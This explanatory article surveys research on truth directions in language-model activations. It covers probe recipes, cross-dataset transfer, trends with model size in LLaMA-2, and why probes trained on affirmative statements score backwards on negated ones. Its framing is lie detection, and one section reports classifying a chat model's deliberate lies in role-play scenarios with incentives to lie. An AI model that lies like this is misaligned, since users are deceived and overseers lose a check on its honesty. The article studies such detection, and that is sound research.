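# Do truth directions in language models converge with model size and layer depth?

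## What is a truth direction, and when do two of them count as the same?

A language model predicts how a text continues. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. A truth direction is a line through the space of these activations, with those for true statements towards one end and those for false statements towards the other. Much of the interest in truth directions comes from lie detection. Models sometimes output a falsehood about something they get right in another setting, and a reliable truth direction would let an outsider detect this from the activations instead of the text.

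Researchers always find a truth direction from a particular collection of labelled sentences. Directions from different collections often disagree, though several studies report that they agree better in larger models and later layers. How much we can conclude from that trend depends first on what it means for two directions to agree.

### Inside the model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design, the transformer, as a running sum. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to that vector. The running sum, called the residual stream, therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the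 layers so far have added. One part of each layer, called attention, also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Here, an activation is the residual stream vector for one token at one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) covers four models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 26 to 42 layers, and activations of 2,304 to 4,096 numbers. A model with more layers does not always have longer activation vectors. For example, Google's Gemma-2-9b has ten more layers than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but its vectors are shorter.

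Information moves only forward through a sentence. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the vector over "The" contains nothing about France, and only the vectors at the end can reflect the whole claim. Most researchers therefore read the activation at the last word or the full stop.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this choice. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked whether the claim was true. They then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The answer moved when the copied activation was over the city's name, the end of the statement including its full stop, or the end of the prompt, where the model had already formed its answer. Since a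 full stop has no subject matter, an activation there that affects the answer probably carries a summary of the sentence. The largest model they tried, LLaMA-2-70B, showed this pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words, so reading at the full stop may disadvantage the largest model on some datasets.

### Finding the direction

A probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts a label, here true or false. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, because researchers fit them separately and they don't change the network they measure. A linear probe only multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector, which researchers call the truth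 direction. Each truth direction is specific to one dataset, one layer and one model.

Two recipes for the weights are common. In logistic regression, as Poulis and Crovella's group set it up, one first subtracts the average activation *m* of the training data from each activation *h* and then models the probability that the statement is true as

p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *m*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

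The dot stands for the multiply-and-add step, and σ squeezes the resulting score into the range from 0 to 1. An optimiser adjusts *w* until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The other recipe needs no optimiser. One averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false statements, and subtracts:

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻.

This difference of means points from the centre of the false statements to the centre of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark call a probe built on it a mass-mean probe.

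Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. Suppose activations also vary with a second feature, such as topic, along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to cancel the interference from that feature, but the difference of means does not. For two bell-shaped clouds of points with the same covariance matrix Σ (a table of how the numbers vary together), Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives Σ⁻¹*θ*, up to length, where *θ* is the difference of means. The two methods therefore give the same direction if the clouds are round.

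The gap can be large. Marks and Tegmark used difference of means and logistic regression to learn two directions from statements about cities, then added each to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false Spanish translations. They scored the effect from 0, meaning no effect, to 1, meaning that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. Difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. A direction can therefore classify statements well even if the model's output depends little on it. Any comparison of directions across datasets or model sizes has to use the same method throughout.

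With so many numbers to fit, a probe could find a truth direction even if the model had not learned one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements they had not seen. With the trained weights, all four scored 1. So the structure comes from the model's training. This does not show that the structure is specifically about truth, because neither recipe distinguishes truth from a feature that happens to accompany it in the sentences used to find the direction.

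### The recurring datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a few datasets that Marks and Tegmark built or adapted and later groups have reused and extended. The statements in each dataset follow a fixed template and are simple enough that a failure is unlikely to come from a model lacking the facts.

| Dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | true |
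| Negated cities | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | true |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | false |
| Larger-than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | false |
| Smaller-than | Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-seven. | true |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that the city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine and that the city of Baghdad is in China. | false |

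The datasets were designed to remove shortcuts for telling true statements from false ones. The countries in false city statements are sampled in proportion to how often they appear in the true ones, so a statement that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, so the whole is true half the time.

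A direction could also track plausible wording instead of truth. In LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of a city statement and the probability the model assigns to its text. For negated city statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Such a direction would do well on the first dataset and badly on the second.

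### When two directions agree

There are two ways to compare truth directions from different datasets. The geometric way is to measure their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The closer it is to 1, the more aligned the directions are.

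The other is transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one dataset labels another. Some studies report accuracy, the share of correct labels. Others report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

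An imaginary model whose activations hold only two numbers makes the relation visible. Suppose that in the training dataset true statements cluster around (2, 0) and false ones around (−2, 0). The difference of means is (4, 0), so the probe scores a statement by its first number and ignores the second. Let every cluster have a round scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5. A second dataset might then lie in any of these ways:

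| Second dataset | True around | False around | Cosine | AUROC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 | almost 1 |
| Tilted | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | 0.45 | almost 1 |
| Perpendicular | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposite | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | −1 | almost 0 |

If the directions are perpendicular, true and false statements get the same spread of scores around zero, so the probe is useless. If the directions are opposite, the probe still separates the two groups cleanly but swaps the labels. Reversing its sign would fix it for this dataset but ruin it for the first one. Anyone using it on mixed text without knowing which sentences need the reversal would get wrong labels with high confidence.

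The tilted case shows why the two measures can differ. Transfer is nearly perfect despite a cosine of only 0.45, because the clusters are tight. If the scatter widens to a standard deviation of 2, the AUROC drops to about 0.76 while the cosine stays the same. For this reason, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data.

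Accuracy can also fall while AUROC stays high. Shifting the whole aligned dataset by five units along the first axis makes the probe classify every statement as true, which gives 50 per cent accuracy. The AUROC stays near 1 because the true statements still score above the false ones. Low accuracy can therefore come from a misplaced cut-off as well as from a wrong direction, unless the researcher re-centres the new data first.

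### Two explanations for failed transfer

The dispute over shared truth directions began with negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural-network probes on affirmative statements in Meta's LLaMA-30B. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts but only 37 to 41 per cent accurate on negated facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

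One explanation is that the model has no shared truth direction at the layer in question, meaning no single direction that separates true from false across many kinds of statement. It may have one pattern for plain claims about cities and an unrelated one for their negations. Bao and colleagues defend this view against Levinstein and Herrmann. They argue that the probing method is unlikely to be the problem, because the same simple probes that fail to generalize across negation in weaker models succeed in more capable ones.

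The rival explanation is that the probe's training data misled it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand, and so labels a cow on a beach as a camel. A probe trained on affirmative sentences could likewise learn to detect "true and contains no negation". They take their results as evidence about the probes and leave open whether the model represents truth at all. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) go further in *Truth is Universal*, arguing that affirmative and negated statements do share a truth direction. In their account, training on affirmative statements yields a mix of this general direction, t_G, and a second direction, t_P, which reverses with a statement's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated).

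Ying and colleagues show that a model can have a shared truth direction even when probes transfer poorly between datasets. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance on two special kinds of lying, but a single probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them.

A joint probe can work on the kinds of data it was trained on whether the model has one shared representation or several separate ones. In the perpendicular case of the two-number model, for example, the datasets have nothing in common, but the diagonal (1, 1) still separates true from false in both because it adds the two unrelated patterns together. The stricter test is whether the direction also works on kinds of statement that weren't used to find it.

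The two explanations call for different fixes when the goal is to detect falsehoods. If the model has no shared direction at the chosen layer, more training sentences will not create one, and the fix is to use another layer or another model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on the cities dataset had an AUROC near 0 on the negated cities from layer 4 to layer 10, but classified them well in the middle layers with the same kind of training data. If the direction exists and the probe missed it, the fix is a better mix of training sentences. Bürger and colleagues fitted affirmative and negated statements together at a single layer of the closely related LLaMA3-8B, and obtained a direction that separated true from false in both with an AUROC of 0.98. In both studies, a direction learned from affirmative statements alone had failed on negated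 ones, and that failure was not enough to tell which fix would work.

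## Do truth directions from different datasets agree more in larger models?

The claim that truth directions agree more in larger models comes from the 2024 revision of a paper by Marks and Tegmark, which compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). The first version, from 2023, covered only two 13B models, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, and listed the single size among its limitations. In the revision, directions from different datasets agreed more in the larger models. The evidence is clearest for statements that compare numbers. For statements about cities, using the directions to change the models' answers worked about as well in the 13B model as in the 70B model.

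### Choosing the activation

Comparing models of different sizes requires the same kind of activation from each. Marks and Tegmark chose which activations to use with the Chicago and Toronto experiment, a technique known as patching. Three groups of activations affected the answer. The group at the end of the prompt already encodes the answer in words, since converting these activations directly into next-token probabilities, without the remaining layers, gives top candidates like "true" and "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark used the middle group, over the statement's last word and full stop.

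They took the full-stop activation from the deepest layer in this group, which is layer 15 of 40 in the 13B model. When they tried the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes came from the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

The 70B model, unlike the two smaller ones, lacked the middle group for Spanish translations. This could make any trend towards agreement in larger models look weaker than it is, but is unlikely to have produced such a trend.

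### What the activations look like at each size

Each activation has thousands of numbers, so Marks and Tegmark used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the activations in two dimensions. The first axis is the direction along which the activations vary most, and the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. PCA doesn't use the true/false labels, so if true and false statements land in separate areas, truth must be among the largest differences between the activations. The models received each statement on its own, with no request to judge whether it was true.

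In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separated clearly within the template datasets, and directions from different datasets often aligned. In the 13B model, the direction along which city statements varied most also separated true from false in other datasets, including messier collections from earlier research.

Model size made the most visible difference for number comparisons. The larger-than and smaller-than datasets use the numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. Each dataset contains all 1,980 ordered pairs of these 45 numbers once. Whenever "*x* is larger than *y*" is true, "*x* is smaller than *y*" is false.

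In the 7B model, these statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty", which is unrelated to truth because exactly half of the statements containing it are true. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in both datasets, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separated along a common direction.

One would expect the 13B results if the model mainly represented which number is bigger. "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than fifty-two" would then have similar activations, although only one is true. A direction learned from the larger-than statements would classify true smaller-than statements as false and false ones as true.

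PCA reveals only large differences, so the 7B model may separate true from false comparisons along a direction with too little variation to reach the top two components. Marks and Tegmark left out small numbers for this reason. LLaMA-13B represents the sizes of numbers on an uneven scale, with a much wider gap between one and ten than between fifty and sixty. When small numbers were included, differences in size dominated the plot and hid the separation between true and false statements, even though the model was the same. Marks and Tegmark also judged by eye whether directions were opposite or shared, without reporting cosine similarities, so the plots don't show how much the agreement grew.

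### Transfer between datasets

Probes do use the labels, so they can find directions that PCA misses. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on cities alone, on cities together with negated cities, on larger-than alone, and on larger-than together with smaller-than. They tested each probe on eight template datasets and three others: 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 assorted claims written by an older OpenAI model and labelled by people, and 31,960 factual statements adapted from earlier research. Some labels in the assorted claims are debatable, such as the one marking "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true.

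They used three kinds of probe at each size: logistic regression, difference of means, and contrast-consistent search. Contrast-consistent search needs no truth labels. It takes pairs of statements, one true and one false, and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair are far apart. For comparison, they asked the models directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and trained a probe on each test dataset itself to see the best a probe could do.

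Probes generalized better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly. A feature like "the first number is bigger" is no help in deciding whether "silla" means "neighbor", so the 13B model must represent something that true comparisons share with true translations, even though the most visible feature of its comparisons pointed in opposite directions for the two datasets. On this evidence, the 13B model is more like the 70B model than it looks in the pictures.

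The 7B results depend more on the choice of probe. Difference-of-means probes did worse than the other two kinds, so the 7B activations contained some transferable information that this simplest method missed. Surface features in those activations may explain the gap, since taking the difference of means does not cancel their interference. Using only difference-of-means probes would therefore overestimate how much agreement improves between 7B and 13B.

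### Changing the model's answers

Marks and Tegmark also compared how strongly each direction influenced the answers of the 13B and 70B models. The prompt contained a few Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by one more for the model to label. As the model processed this final statement, they added the truth direction to the middle group of activations, those over the statement's last word and full stop. They scaled the direction so that adding it would make the probe score an average false statement like an average true one.

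Their score compares the shift in the answers with the normal gap between true and false statements. Let *D* be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Then

score = (*D* for false statements after the change − *D* for false statements) / (*D* for true statements − *D* for false statements).

Suppose *D* is normally −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the intervention raises it to 0.3 for the false statements. *D* has then moved 0.9 of the 1.2 between the two values, so the score is 0.75. The reverse test subtracts the direction from true statements and measures the movement towards FALSE in the same way.

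Scores can exceed 1. In the 2023 version, LLaMA-13B gave TRUE an average probability of 77 per cent for true statements. Applying the most effective direction to these statements made it give FALSE an average probability of 92 per cent instead. This scored 1.41 because the model gave FALSE a higher probability for the altered true statements than it normally does for false ones.

In the revised paper, the difference of means gave these scores:

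| Direction learned from | Test | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger-than and smaller-than | False to true | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Larger-than and smaller-than | True to false | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| Cities and negated cities | False to true | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Cities and negated cities | True to false | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The direction from number comparisons had about twice as much effect or more in the 70B model, while the direction from cities had slightly less. If the 70B model's answers were simply easier to change, both directions should have had more effect, so that can't explain the rise. A gain only for number comparisons fits the pictures, where the two comparison datasets went from opposite directions to a common one.

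Size may still make a difference for cities. The city direction already scored close to 1 at 13B, so it had little room to improve on this test. The unification may happen at a smaller model size for cities than for numbers.

In the 13B model, directions again transferred accurately between datasets but had little influence on the model's answers. Probes trained on number comparisons labelled Spanish translations with over 95 per cent accuracy, yet the difference-of-means direction from larger-than and smaller-than moved the answers about those translations only a quarter of the way from false to true. Classification had little room left to improve at 13B, but the effect on answers had much more. Whether directions agree by 13B or only somewhere before 70B therefore depends on whether one measures classification accuracy or the effect on answers.

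The table has no 7B column because Marks and Tegmark reported these interventions only for the two larger models, so the causal evidence compares just two sizes. The 70B scores may also be too low, because they come from Spanish translations, where that model lacks the middle group.

### Truth or likely text

All of this agreement could be because the directions track how likely a statement's wording is rather than whether the statement is true. If larger models represent likelihood more consistently, probes would transfer better between datasets in those models even without a shared truth direction.

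For Spanish translations, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.95 between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, which is higher than for cities. For negated Spanish translations the correlation is −0.89, so the true statements are mostly the less likely ones. Number comparisons contain no negation, but LLaMA-13B still gives a higher probability to the false statement "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" than to the true statement "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four".

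Because of these correlations, a detector of likely text would also do well on the Spanish translations, so the best transfer result, accuracy above 95 per cent, is weaker evidence for a truth direction than it first appears. However, the probe was trained on number comparisons, where likelihood would not have helped it much, so it is less likely to have learned to detect likely text. The negated translations are the stricter test for any probe.

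They also built a dataset to isolate likelihood. LLaMA-13B wrote 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending with either the token the model considered most likely or the one it ranked hundredth. One passage reads like the opening of a market report on knitted sweaters, and another like a programmer's question on a help forum. The passages contain nothing true or false for a probe to learn. Probes trained on them failed to classify true and false statements accurately, which is good evidence that the probes trained on facts had learned more than likelihood.

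The interventions are less reassuring. In the 2023 version, Marks and Tegmark reported these scores for LLaMA-2-13B:

| Direction learned from | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.81 |

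They described the likely-text directions as having much less effect than the corresponding truth directions. This is right for logistic regression, but with the difference of means, a direction learned from text with no factual content moved false statements almost as far towards TRUE as one learned from facts about cities. It also had more effect than the revised paper's 13B direction from number comparisons, which scored 0.26 and 0.53. This may be because the interventions were tested on Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide. A high intervention score on this dataset shows that a direction influences the answer, but it is poor evidence that the direction represents truth. Repeating the interventions on negated translations would separate truth from likelihood much better.

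### Increasingly general abstractions

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the size trend arises because small models mostly represent surface characteristics of the text, such as the presence of a particular word, while large models also represent abstract concepts that apply across many subjects and sentence forms, possibly including truth. They place concepts of intermediate generality between these two, such as accurate recall of a fact or the close association between "Beijing" and "China". They suggest, more tentatively, that a single model progresses similarly from its early layers to its later ones, based on plots of the cities and negated cities datasets in the 13B model.

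The middling concepts are what make directions disagree. Close association goes with truth in the cities dataset, because "Beijing is in China" is true. In the negated dataset it goes with falsehood, because "Beijing is not in China" is false. Suppose that truth moves an activation a distance *a* along one axis, and close association moves it a distance *b* along a perpendicular axis. The step from false to true is then (*a*, *b*) for cities and (*a*, −*b*) for negated cities, and the cosine similarity between these two directions is

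(*a*² − *b*²) / (*a*² + *b*²).

If association is three times as strong as truth, the cosine is −0.8 and the datasets separate in nearly opposite directions. The cosine is 0 if the two are equally strong and 0.8 if truth is three times as strong. These three cases match the opposite, perpendicular and shared directions in the pictures.

If this account is right, training on statements together with their negations should give a better direction than training on the statements alone. Averaging (*a*, *b*) and (*a*, −*b*) gives (*a*, 0), which cancels association and leaves only truth. Marks and Tegmark found this improvement in the 2023 version of their paper. For LLaMA-13B, adding negated cities to the training data raised the difference-of-means scores from 0.72 to 0.95 for false to true, and from 1.28 to 1.41 for true to false. With logistic regression, the scores rose from 0.52 to 0.66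 and from 0.24 to 0.58. The negated statements add no new cities or countries, so the improvement probably comes from the cancellation rather than from a wider range of facts.

The hypothesis has a gap, because in the same formula the cosine can go from −0.8 to 0.8 without any new feature appearing. Truth only has to become stronger relative to association. A model with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 still has a truth feature, though a weaker one than a model with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. The pictures from the 13B and 70B models therefore fit two explanations equally well. The larger model may have acquired a concept of truth that the smaller one lacked, or it may give more weight to a concept that both have. For these two models, the transfer from number comparisons to Spanish favours the second explanation, since the 13B model already had something the two subjects shared. The question remains open for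 the 7B model.

### How much three models can establish

The three models support a fairly modest claim about LLaMA-2 on simple, uncontroversial statements. In larger models, truth directions transferred better between datasets, and the direction from number comparisons had more influence on answers about an unrelated subject. The pictures, transfer tests and interventions agree on this, which matters because each could mislead on its own. However, they are not independent replications, since all three come from the same models and largely the same sentences.

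Three models are too few to show the shape of the trend. No model was tested between 13B and 70B, a more than fivefold increase in parameters, so the truth directions for number comparisons could have come to agree with the others gradually or all at once. With only one trained model per size, we also can't tell how much the results would vary if Meta had trained a second 13B model from a different random starting point.

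The choice of layer adds another uncertainty. In the 13B model, the directions for cities and negated cities go from opposite to shared across the layers. If the chosen layer was at an earlier stage of this process in the 13B model than in the 70B model, a difference in depth would look like an effect of size. Marks and Tegmark say that their pictures looked much the same for any layer from the early middle to the late middle, which makes this less likely. But they used layer 12 instead of 15 to show cities and negated cities at right angles in the 13B model, so the choice does matter for at least one pair of datasets.

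Educated people widely believe every true statement in the template datasets, so Marks and Tegmark could not tell a direction for truth from a direction for common belief, and larger models may be converging on either.

Later work on other models suggests a similar trend but does not settle its cause. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) covers Gemma and Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the smaller models separated true from false less clearly. Bao and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and link consistent truth directions to capability. Capability usually rises with size, but a well-trained small model can outperform a poorly trained large one. Results from LLaMA-2 alone cannot show whether size or capability matters.

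## Why do some truth probes score backwards on negated statements?

The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained on affirmative statements did worse than chance on negated ones. A probe that had learned nothing about truth would score at chance, so these probes had probably learned something that carries over to negated statements with its sign reversed. Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions that can't be distinguished using affirmative statements alone. The general direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does the same for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones, where it points towards the false statements. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the sum of the two, so it scores backwards on negated statements when t_P is stronger than t_G.

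### Two directions in one activation

Each statement gets two labels. The first, τ, is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second, *s*, is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Bürger and colleagues then approximate the statement's activation *a* as

*a* ≈ *μ* + τ t_G + τ*s* t_P.

Here *μ* is the average activation of the statement's dataset. Affirmative and negated statements on the same topic have separate averages, so *μ* absorbs both the subject matter and the mere presence of "not". Four statements about Paris show what remains:

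| Statement | τ | *s* | Activation minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| The city of Paris is in Australia. | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

The step from false to true is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe therefore learns the direction t_G + t_P from affirmative statements and t_G − t_P from negated ones.

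To estimate the two directions, Bürger and colleagues use least squares: they choose the t_G and t_P that make the squared distances between real and approximated activations as small as possible in total. If all four kinds of statement are equally common, the solution is simple. Call the difference of means *d*_A for affirmative statements and *d*_N for negated ones. Then

t_G = (*d*_A + *d*_N) / 4 and t_P = (*d*_A − *d*_N) / 4.

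So t_G points along the average of the two differences, in which t_P cancels out.

### From opposite directions to a shared one

Let *g* be the length of t_G and *p* the length of t_P, and assume that the two are perpendicular. The dot product of t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P is then *g*² − *p*², and each has length √(*g*² + *p*²). The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated directions is therefore

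(*g*² − *p*²) / (*g*² + *p*²).

This formula follows from Bürger and colleagues' model, though they do not state it. It has the same form as the formula for truth and close association in Marks and Tegmark's account. The cosine is negative if t_P is longer, zero if the lengths are equal and positive if t_G is longer.

Suppose that t_P keeps a length of 2 while t_G grows from 1 to 4, and that the statements of each kind have a round scatter with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROCs below are all for negated statements:

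| Length of t_G | Cosine between affirmative and negated directions | AUROC of a probe trained on affirmative statements | AUROC of t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | −0.28 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | almost 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.84 | almost 1 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.98 | almost 1 |
| 4 | 0.60 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

The rows differ only in the length of t_G, which increases down the table. Someone who saw only the first, third and last rows might think they described three different kinds of model, with opposite, perpendicular and shared truth directions respectively. The affirmative probe goes from almost entirely wrong to almost entirely right as t_G triples in length. Even in the first row, where that probe scores 0.03, t_G separates true from false negated statements with an AUROC of 0.92. A probe can therefore score backwards even when the same activations contain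 a usable shared direction.

Treating t_G and t_P as perpendicular assumes that true and false statements lie as far apart among affirmative statements as among negated ones. If they don't, the cosine moves further from zero, but its sign still depends only on whether t_G or t_P is longer. The assumption is roughly right in LLaMA3-8B. Bürger and colleagues compared t_G and t_P with two principal components, which are always perpendicular, and found cosines of 0.98 and 0.97, so the angle between t_G and t_P is at least 64 degrees. At 64 degrees, the first cosine in the table would be −0.64 instead of −0.60.

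Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured a case close to the top of the table in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the same negated facts. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, so by the formula t_P was about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

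Vicidomini also looked for the strongest direction in the differences between true and false statements, using both affirmative and negated pairs without marking which were which. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G, as expected if t_P is longer than t_G. An unsupervised search for a truth direction in this model would therefore have found t_P, which reverses under negation.

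In the middle layers of LLaMA3-8B, the two directions are more evenly matched. Poulis and colleagues found that each accounts for about a third of the truth-related variance at layer 12 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though they regard this balance as a temporary stage in the model's processing. Equal lengths imply a cosine near zero, so an affirmative probe should be close to useless on negated statements at this layer, rather than reliably backwards. This fits Bürger and colleagues' finding that true and false negated statements overlapped along the affirmative direction at layer 12 of their own model.

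### What the polarity-sensitive direction represents

The product τ*s* is +1 for both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France", and −1 for the same two statements with Australia in place of France. So t_P marks whether the claim would be true without any "not".

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found such a direction by another method in Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the three LLaMA-2 models that Marks and Tegmark compared. They wrote four versions of each city statement, affirming or denying that the city is in the right or the wrong country, and searched for directions along which the differences between versions vary more than the activations themselves. Of the three directions that stood out, the first separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the claim was true with any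 negation removed, and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. The method always returns perpendicular directions, so this result is not further evidence that t_G and t_P are perpendicular.

The direction t_P may exist because the model processes negated statements in two steps. For "The city of Paris is not in France", it could first retrieve the fact that Paris is in France and then reverse the answer because of the "not". The retrieved fact would be represented along t_P and the final answer along t_G. A probe that scores backwards on negated statements would then be measuring the intermediate result instead of the final one. The experiments are consistent with this sequence but do not show that the model carries it out.

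### Is the general direction more than an average?

Least squares will produce a t_G from any data, and even the average of two unrelated truth directions, one for affirmative statements and one for negated ones, can separate true from false in both groups. The AUROC of 0.98 that Bürger and colleagues report for LLaMA3-8B is therefore not enough to show that the model has a general truth direction. Their stronger evidence comes from statements they left out of the fit.

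The experiment covered six topics, each with an affirmative and a negated dataset: city locations, Spanish translations, symbols of chemical elements, classes of animals, home countries of inventors, and assorted scientific facts. The directions t_G and t_P were fitted to five topics and tested on the sixth, with each topic held out in turn. On the held-out topics, t_G had AUROCs close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P had AUROCs close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

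Once its training data included negations, ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on t_G. On unseen topics, logistic regression labelled 94.6 per cent of statements correctly and TTPD 93.9 per cent. TTPD fits a logistic regression to two numbers per activation, its position along t_G and its position along a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements. It needs the second number because the best cut-off along t_G differs slightly between the two kinds of statement. For simple statements, the balanced training data evidently mattered more than the method.

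An unseen topic is still a fairly easy test, because the sentences have the same two forms as the training data. Generalization to new sentence forms is harder to explain if there are two separate directions. When Bürger and colleagues fitted a single direction to affirmative city statements, it worked on affirmative scientific facts but failed on negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data fixed that failure. It also improved the separation of true from false conjunctions ("and") and disjunctions ("or"), although the training data contained neither. Adding conjunctions and disjunctions as well improved results only marginally. TTPD, trained only on English, was a few percentage points less accurate on German translations than on the originals.

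In LLaMA3-8B, true and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along t_G but not along t_P, for both larger-than and smaller-than statements. This is even stronger evidence that the model doesn't sort every statement into affirmative or negated and use a different truth direction for each group, because the comparisons would then behave like one group or the other. Bürger and colleagues cite this result as their reason for describing the activations with t_G and t_P instead of separate affirmative and negated directions, which would span the same plane. Without training on comparisons, TTPD correctly labelled 98 per cent of the larger-than statements and 99 per cent of the smaller-than statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, these two datasets had separated in opposite directions.

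The test furthest from the training data used the model's own lies. Bürger and colleagues gave the chat version of LLaMA3-8B 26 role-playing scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one, an estate agent needs to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. The first author sorted the 208 replies by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. TTPD classified 94 per cent of these correctly, the difference of means 90 per cent and logistic regression 79 per cent. The choice of method mattered here, and much of the gap came from the direction itself, since the AUROC was about 1 along t_G and 0.86 along the logistic regression direction.

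A classifier could do well on these scenarios by detecting the incentive to lie instead of the lie itself. Honest replies given despite such an incentive can test for this, and TTPD labelled 82 per cent of them correctly, but there were only six. The headline figure also excludes 18 ambiguous lies, such as admitting to "a minor issue" with termites a year ago, on which accuracy was 59 per cent.

### What the two directions leave out

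Bürger and colleagues tested how much of the model's truth representation t_G and t_P capture. They subtracted each dataset's average activation and then averaged its true and false statements separately, which removes differences between topics and most of the variation unrelated to truth. They then applied PCA to the averages. For affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60 per cent of the remaining variance. When negated statements were included, two components together explained more than 60 per cent, and both closely matched t_G and t_P.

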